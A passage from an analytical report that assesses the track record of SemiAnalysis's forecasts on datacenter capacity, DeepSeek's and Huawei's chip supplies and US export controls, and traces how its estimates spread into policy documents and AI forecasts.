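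Patel's recent numbers suggest that the 2024 forecast for AI was too low. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, from August 2026, he said the world would add 30 GW of computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. He agreed with his interviewer that the total would then exceed 200 GW. Subtracting the last two years leaves at least 80 GW at the end of 2026, twice the original forecast for AI. The 200 GW was a round number offered in conversation, so this doesn't prove that the forecast was too low. It seems to have been about right or too cautious, and it was certainly not exaggerated. Outsiders can't check the forecast of 96 GW for all datacenters, because no public count covers non-AI datacenters on the same basis.

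In 2025, SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that growth at Amazon's cloud business would recover. Its reported growth rose from about 17% in the second quarter of that year to 24% in the fourth.

### The dispute over delayed datacenters

In 2026 SemiAnalysis got into a public argument about whether half of that year's US datacenters were running late. The argument began on 24 February with a report by Sightline Climate, another firm that sells market data. Sightline had counted 140 large projects worldwide, with at least 16 GW of capacity, that developers planned to complete in 2026. Sightline's own summary, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), said that 30–50% of that pipeline was unlikely to come online by the end of the year.

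Sightline had reasons for this. Only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although datacenters typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and developers quietly changed the target dates of 10%.

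The claim then grew as news outlets repeated it. In April, Bloomberg published Sightline's US figures, with 12 GW due in 2026 and only about a third of it under construction. Futurism cited Bloomberg for the claim that about half of the US datacenters due to open that year would be delayed or cancelled, which presented the top of Sightline's 30–50% range as the estimate. TechSpot applied that range, which was worldwide, to the US alone.

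Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They wrote that over the previous six months SemiAnalysis had changed its year-end forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites by only about 1%, and its forecast for colocation (space that operators rent to others) by less than 5%.

SemiAnalysis argued that Sightline's list was far too short, since the top two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. It also argued that most of the "delayed" projects never had a realistic 2026 date. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later.

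Other data support the point about speculative projects. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites a figure from the research firm Wood Mackenzie that only 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity was under active development. CleanTechnica took this as a sign of trouble, but such a low share would also result if developers announced many more datacenters than they could build.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which projects to count. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the reply, forecast that the US would add 21 GW in 2026, far more than the 12 GW on Sightline's list. If half of Sightline's 12 GW slipped but SemiAnalysis had never counted those 6 GW, SemiAnalysis's forecast would not change. Each firm could then be right about its own list, but the headline about half of all US datacenters would still be wrong.

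Knuhtsen and colleagues weaken a good argument by dismissing Sightline's estimates as "vibe-coded", meaning that someone had an AI tool compile press releases without checking them. The free part of their article gives no evidence that Sightline worked this way. They were also defending a product that competes with Sightline's.

### Why a stable forecast may still be wrong

The 1% revision shows that SemiAnalysis's forecast barely changed, but not that it was accurate, since an analyst who ignored all new evidence would not revise at all. SemiAnalysis does update its model, but the 1% is a net change. If 1 GW of a 10 GW forecast were delayed and analysts found another 0.9 GW elsewhere, the total would fall by only 1% even though a tenth of the original capacity was late.

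A mistake that affects every site would not show up in the revisions either. If the firm's construction timelines were all two months too short, many sites would look on schedule until the last weeks of the year.

SemiAnalysis's own account of a Nebius datacenter in New Jersey shows how this can happen. The developer promised 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was almost ready. The shell had gone up very quickly, but satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing the second half of the cooling equipment. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026.

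A fair test would compare the December 2025 version of the forecast, site by site, with the capacity that had working power and cooling on 31 December 2026. Clients who kept the old workbook can do this in early 2027, but everyone else would need SemiAnalysis to publish it.

### Predictions still open

Several of SemiAnalysis's larger predictions include dates, which makes them useful for judging the firm later. Most have no error range, so any cutoff for a miss is partly arbitrary.

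| Prediction | Made | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, writes over 20% of daily GitHub commits (saved code changes) by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | A share of 20% or less |
| The US adds 21 GW of datacenter capacity in 2026 | June 2026 | Less than 19 GW or more than 23 GW |
| SpaceX has about 10 GW by the end of 2027 | August 2026 | Less than 9 GW in total |
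| OpenAI and Anthropic control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028 | August 2026 | Less than half, weighted by chip performance |
| China has 30 GW of AI computing or less in 2028 | August 2026 | More than 30 GW |
| Onsite power plants supply well over half of new US datacenters from 2028 | June 2026 | Half or less of the capacity added in 2028 |
| Oracle's New Mexico campus gets its first power in 2029 | June 2026 | First power in any other year |

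SemiAnalysis's Claude Code forecast comes due within weeks. At the time of the forecast, the firm put the tool's share of public commits at 4%, but it predicted a share of all daily commits. Outsiders can't see private repositories, so a fair assessment has to use public commits for both dates.

The forecast for Oracle's campus is unusually easy to test because Oracle disagrees with it. In June Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to have no power until 2029 because it depends on a new gas pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route.

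The SpaceX forecast is ambiguous, which could let the firm claim a hit too easily. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) says the company is on track to build about 10 GW by the end of 2027, but elsewhere discusses whether it could build more than 10 GW in 2027 alone. The paper forecasts 2 GW at the end of 2026, so the second reading means a total of at least 12 GW a year later. A total of 10 GW would be a hit on the first reading and a miss on the second.

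They also forecast that SpaceX would reach $300 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2027. Even at $50 billion a year per gigawatt, the top of their assumed price range, SpaceX would need to rent out 6 GW. Patel said later that month that most computing would still sell for under $20 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2027, although he thought SpaceX could charge more because it builds before it has a customer.

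Patel's prediction about OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the word "usable". He expects each to have more than 5 GW at the end of 2026 and thinks they might take 45% of the 50 GW that the world adds in 2027. Even if they then took 80% of the 70 GW added in 2028, which he thinks would be difficult, they would have about 89 GW out of more than 200 GW, or less than half. His claim works only because newer chips do three to five times as much per watt, and the two labs would own or rent a large share of the newest ones. The prediction will probably look wrong if it is measured in gigawatts, even if everything goes as Patel expects.

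The result could also depend on who counts as the user. Patel counts computing as Anthropic's when Amazon uses it to sell Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that decisions about such arrangements may change its estimates for the two labs by around 10–25%. A 10% cut would reduce a 55% share to just under half. Patel also said the prediction depends on the current trend continuing, and that regulation or a decision to hold back the best models could slow the labs down. Those conditions are sensible, but if he gets credit should the prediction come true, they should not excuse him if it fails.

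### The missing scorecard

SemiAnalysis does not publish a complete scored record of its forecasts, and no outside group appears to have compiled one. Readers mostly see the firm's own list of successes. Knuhtsen and colleagues recall, for example, that they warned clients about delays at Core Scientific's datacenter in Denton, Texas, before its tenant CoreWeave reported earnings in late 2025. Core Scientific had promised CoreWeave 250 MW across several sites by the end of that year, but satellite images from October showed several buildings at Denton without cooling equipment. The warning was useful, and others could have checked the evidence for it.

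The list of successes also includes a forecast for a date that had not yet arrived. In June 2026 they wrote that SemiAnalysis had "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, because the figure exactly matched the company's guidance. The match shows only that two forecasts agreed, and CoreWeave could still miss both.

Lists like this inflate a reputation even when every item is true. Suppose a firm makes 100 forecasts and half come true. If its later articles mention 30 of the hits and two of the misses, a regular reader will see a success rate of 94%. News coverage adds to the effect because a correct early warning makes a better story than a failed forecast. The firm's GPT-4 and Blackwell disclosures are among its best known partly because Nvidia later backed up the main points, so even a careful outsider who starts from famous cases will see a sample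 with too many successes.

A proper record would include every forecast in a dated copy of each industry model, whether or not the firm later wrote about it. It would also compare those forecasts with a simple baseline, such as companies' own guidance or a rule that new developers always finish several months late. That rule would have predicted the Nebius delay. SemiAnalysis has the old workbooks and could publish them after a year or two, when they would have lost most of their value to investors.

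## China, export controls and the use of SemiAnalysis figures in AI policy and forecasting

SemiAnalysis's estimates about China have played a larger part in politics than the rest of its work, and they are harder to check. Chinese AI labs and chipmakers have good reason to hide what they own, since some of it may have reached them in violation of US export controls. American officials and AI companies have used the estimates anyway, often to argue for changing those controls.

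### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. News outlets reported that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million on training, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. At the end of the month, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) replied in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000 Hopper GPUs" and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

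Nvidia's Hopper chips differ a lot. US rules have barred the full version, the H100, from China since its release. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links to other chips, and Nvidia could sell it in China until October 2023. The H20 does far fewer calculations per second but has more memory, and Nvidia could still sell it there when the report appeared.

The $6 million and the $1.6 billion measure different things, so both could be right. DeepSeek's paper on V3, the base model for R1, gives 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. The policy analyst Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress that this comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Epoch AI used other details in the paper to estimate $5.3 million for the main training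 run. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion is for all the servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, including their use for trading and for running finished models.

Patel and colleagues were less sure of their $1.6 billion figure than the headlines suggested. They were "confident" only that hardware spending exceeded $500 million, less than a third of that figure. Their count included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so most of the other 30,000 would have to be H20s. The free part of the article doesn't explain how they counted these chips and refers readers to the paid accelerator model.

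In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also admitted for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and said it had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s, according to CTV News. This fits SemiAnalysis's account of a company with more hardware than its headline model needed, but it doesn't show how much more.

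Whether DeepSeek had H100s is still disputed. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had "large volumes" of them, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. SemiAnalysis was right that $6 million was a small part of DeepSeek's spending. Its count of 50,000 chips is plausible but unconfirmed. NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), published three weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, called the number of H800s High-Flyer had bought "unknown", which is still a fair summary of the public evidence.

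### How the DeepSeek estimate reached Congress

Amodei used the estimate carefully in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that he couldn't be certain it was true, and corrected his own earlier statements that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He concluded that DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major US labs, so its success didn't show that chips had stopped mattering. He also concluded from the mix of chips that the export controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s.

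Both conclusions depend on SemiAnalysis's estimate. If DeepSeek had only 10,000 chips, it would have achieved its results with far fewer, and the case that controls forced it to become efficient would be stronger. Amodei's main argument depends much less on the estimate. He expected the most powerful AI to need millions of chips, and thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. That argument holds whether DeepSeek had 10,000 chips or 60,000.

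The House select committee on competition with China was less careful. Its April 2025 report on DeepSeek cited SemiAnalysis for the claim that the company had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tech Policy Press notes that this total included A100s, which probably explain the extra 10,000, since SemiAnalysis had written that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls. Adding them is reasonable, but "around" had become "at least". The committee's Democratic members then wrote that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". But SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek could use for all purposes, and DeepSeek said V3 needed 2,048.

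### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Huawei makes the Ascend, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) describes a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. It does almost twice as many calculations per second as the rack and has 3.6 times the memory. It also draws 4.1 times the power, which Patel and colleagues thought China could easily supply.

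They also wrote that it was a "common misconception" that the 910C was made in China. TSMC in Taiwan had made the vast majority of the processor dies, and Huawei had got around US sanctions by buying them through another company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis had helped to spread that misconception six months earlier, when it wrote that Huawei relied primarily on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and that the TSMC supply was small by comparison. The later account is better supported, because every 910B and 910C that the US government, the teardown firm TechInsights and others had opened contained TSMC dies. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in the 910C again, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

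SemiAnalysis's production figures are more doubtful. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, called that number "significantly off the mark" and forecast 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs. They reasoned that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC dies and that SMIC could make over a million more using a small share of its capacity.

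Later reporting suggests a figure between the two. Particle.news cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to double 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies roughly 300,000 in 2025. That is less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the same chip and well above Kessler's limit for all Ascend chips. Some of the gap could come from definitions. Kessler may have left out chips made with stockpiled TSMC dies, and planned output is not the same as chips shipped.

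SemiAnalysis was also more pessimistic than Huawei about 2026. It expected high-bandwidth memory to run short because China would use up its stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks by the end of 2025. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs.

The numbers in the free articles don't fully support this. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. Even if every Ascend in SemiAnalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025 had used eight stacks, Huawei would have needed only 10.5 million. The remaining 2.5 million and CXMT's 2 million would be enough for about 560,000 910Cs, close to Huawei's reported plan. Other Chinese chipmakers may have used the leftover stacks, or Huawei may have lost some in packaging. One of the two articles calls the stockpile Huawei's and the other calls it China's, and the forecast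 depends on which is right.

SemiAnalysis seems to have identified the right bottleneck. Epoch AI has since also concluded that HBM limits Huawei most, and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output in a year.

### SMIC, satellite images and a teardown

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described how Chinese chip factories, or fabs, were getting around controls on chipmaking tools. Exporters need a license to supply fabs on the US Entity List. SMIC had a listed fab and an unlisted one connected by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. The unlisted fab could import advanced tools on the claim that it made only older types of chip. Huawei's network of affiliated companies was doing the same, putting unlisted fabs next to listed ones. They estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools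 in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Patel and colleagues inferred from the layout of the two fabs that they share tools. This is a sensible guess, but satellite images can only prove that the fabs are connected, not what moves along the track. A regulator who waits for proof will probably be too late. The $7.3 billion is an estimate of the kind described earlier, with no published error range.

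A teardown gives firmer evidence about a much narrower question. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026) reports the first results from SemiAnalysis's new laboratory in Oregon. Staff there cut open the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes with its newest process, N+3, and photographed its transistors under an electron microscope. The closest wires were 32.5 nanometers apart from center to center, compared with 36 in Intel's latest process, 18A.

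Ahmad and Wagner admit that the title makes this sound like a bigger achievement than it is. The N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which is several generations old, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports that its density trails 18A's by 38%. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns in one step, so it prints them in several, which costs more and leaves more room for error. The chip is also inefficient. An Apple low-power core did 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts.

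Anyone with the same phone and the right equipment can repeat these measurements. A supply estimate can't be checked this way, and it can't establish who made a particular die. But a teardown doesn't show how many chips a fab makes or throws away. Ahmad and Wagner also warn that some of their measurements come from only a few cuts.

TechInsights had examined the same chip three months earlier. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 works for phones but not for datacenter AI chips, because too few of the much larger dies would be usable. SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies assumed an older process, so this finding doesn't refute it. But the finding makes it risky to treat a good phone chip as evidence that China can mass-produce accelerators.

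### What SemiAnalysis has argued about export controls

SemiAnalysis has changed its verdict on the controls more than its advice. In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly "failing". By October 2024 the firm called them effective but leaky, and in September 2025 it wrote that they were working. It wanted tighter rules on chipmaking both when it thought the controls were failing and when it thought they were working. These positions are consistent, since a leaky rule can still do some good.

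US rules covered foreign-made tools for listed fabs if more than 25% of their content was American. The 2024 article's most drastic proposal was to lower that threshold to 0%, which would let Washington block Dutch and Japanese tools too. SemiAnalysis admitted that allies would be angry, that China would retaliate and that toolmakers would try to redesign their products without American parts. It thought the risk was worth taking if AI was going to transform society within a decade.

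The firm was more critical of the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control chip exports worldwide. The rule let the US and 18 close allies buy freely, kept the ban on countries such as China, and limited everyone else. Most of the limited countries could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, not counting small orders and purchases by approved companies. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, wrote that the rule made sense if AI would soon decide which country led the world, but would hurt American competitiveness if AI took longer to matter. They also called it "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would find it easiest to get approval.

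SemiAnalysis takes a middle position on chip sales to China. In September 2025 it accepted sales of the H20 but opposed sales of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with more than ten times the H20's computing power. It wanted the US to allow better chips only once China could make large numbers of something competitive with an improved H20. The Commerce Department went further, and by January 2026 it had issued a rule allowing sales of the more powerful H200 to China if exporters certified that the military wouldn't use the chips, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026).

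### How both sides can use the same work

The Huawei reports are the most useful to supporters of tighter controls. If memory is the bottleneck, the US and South Korea can hold back China's whole accelerator industry by controlling that one component. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies China could produce. The reports also support imposing controls without warning, because Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the memory controls and their enforcement.

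Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites SemiAnalysis in six footnotes. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the diffusion rule and lower the limit for small orders, which SemiAnalysis had identified as a loophole. Anthropic also used SemiAnalysis's CloudMatrix article to argue that Huawei's chips do only half as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's. This argument is weaker than it looks because SemiAnalysis says in the same article that power isn't a limiting factor in China.

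Opponents can use that article too. It shows that Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and that China has the electricity to run them. They can also cite SemiAnalysis's evidence that SMIC and CXMT are expanding quickly. On this view, the controls delay China by a few years at most, while American companies lose sales that would fund research, Chinese developers stop using American software, and Huawei gets a protected home market. Oracle, which SemiAnalysis expected to lose most from the diffusion rule, made a different objection in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), which called the rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad".

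SemiAnalysis answers that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls and will build one whether or not Nvidia sells there. In its view, American chips would only help Chinese labs through the memory shortage. The argument is persuasive if the shortage is as severe as SemiAnalysis says. If CXMT increases production faster, which SemiAnalysis admits is possible, the US would still give up the sales but would delay China less.

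The firm's answer to American toolmakers is weaker. Two California members of Congress had warned that the controls could put some companies into a "death spiral". SemiAnalysis replied that the toolmakers had just had two of their best years ever, which refutes the claim about existing controls. But SemiAnalysis also says a main reason for those good years was that Chinese companies exploited loopholes and bought early, so the toolmakers' profits in that period don't show how strict controls would affect them.

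### The Google memo, the "GPU-poor" and podcasts

SemiAnalysis has also influenced how people talk about AI competition. In May 2023, it published a Google memo arguing that Google had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors, and that OpenAI didn't either. According to the memo, volunteers were improving open models quickly and cheaply, so customers would have little reason to pay for closed ones. SemiAnalysis said it disagreed with the memo, but many people who later quoted the memo left that out.

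That August, in the same article that predicted Google's lead over OpenAI, SemiAnalysis argued nearly the opposite. It divided the field into a few companies with tens of thousands of top accelerators and the "GPU-poor", the startups and academics with far fewer, and said that much of the GPU-poor's work would come to nothing. The phrase became common shorthand. DeepSeek looked like a counterexample until SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 50,000 Hopper GPUs. The estimate favored a theory that the firm had made popular, though that doesn't make it wrong.

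Patel's podcast appearances bring these ideas to people who don't read the newsletter. On Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, he said that DeepSeek had shaped its model around Nvidia's Hopper chips. He is sometimes more careful in conversation than in print. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, he said Huawei had allegedly received over $500 million of wafers for Ascend chips in a year, but that he hadn't been able to validate this. The CloudMatrix article states a figure of about $500 million as fact.

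### How much AI forecasts depend on these numbers

Forecasters often need a starting figure, and SemiAnalysis is one of the few sources for one. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays predicting very powerful AI by about 2027, used an estimate from SemiAnalysis and others that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Aschenbrenner treated these as equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s and assumed that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030.

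The forecast dates depend far more on the assumed growth rate than on that first number. At tenfold growth every two years, a starting point that is wrong by a factor of two moves every later date by about seven months. The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, so the same error in the starting stock would move its dates by about ten months.

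Estimates of electricity use are more sensitive to errors in their inputs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on US datacenters multiplies the number of servers by the power each one uses. With that method, counting 20% too many AI servers makes the estimate of their electricity use 20% too high.

### One estimate, many citations

In 2025, an AI company's chief executive, a congressional committee and the technology press gave similar numbers for DeepSeek's chips, all of which trace back to SemiAnalysis. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* repeated the estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called it "a finding". Because these sources all rely on SemiAnalysis, their agreement does not independently confirm the estimate.

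| Source | Wording | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | "We believe" DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs | Their own estimate |
| Amodei | Reportedly 50,000 Hopper chips, possibly untrue | SemiAnalysis |
| Tom's Hardware | A fleet of 50,000 Hopper GPUs | SemiAnalysis |
| House report, as described by Claims Journal | At least 60,000 Nvidia processors | SemiAnalysis |
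| House Select Committee on China, Democratic members | Developed using over 60,000 chips | The House report |

If an estimate is typically off by 30%, the average of four independent estimates of that quality would typically be off by about 15%, because some of the errors cancel out. When four articles repeat the same estimate, the figure is still typically off by 30%, but readers will trust it more.

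The links to SemiAnalysis become harder to trace over time. In its January 2026 letter, the House committee says that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips and cites its own report from the previous April, in a footnote that doesn't mention SemiAnalysis. The letter also quotes Nvidia's internal records, which give 2.788 million H800 hours for training V3. This is exactly the figure in DeepSeek's paper, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it, in which case the records don't independently confirm it.

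Even when two expert estimates agree, they may not be independent. 3DTested reports that SemiAnalysis and Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the think tank RAND, both put Huawei's supply of TSMC dies at about 3 million. But SemiAnalysis credits Heim as a source for a chart in its DeepSeek article, so the two have shared material before. TechInsights' teardown is better evidence that Huawei used TSMC dies at all, because its staff examined the chip directly.
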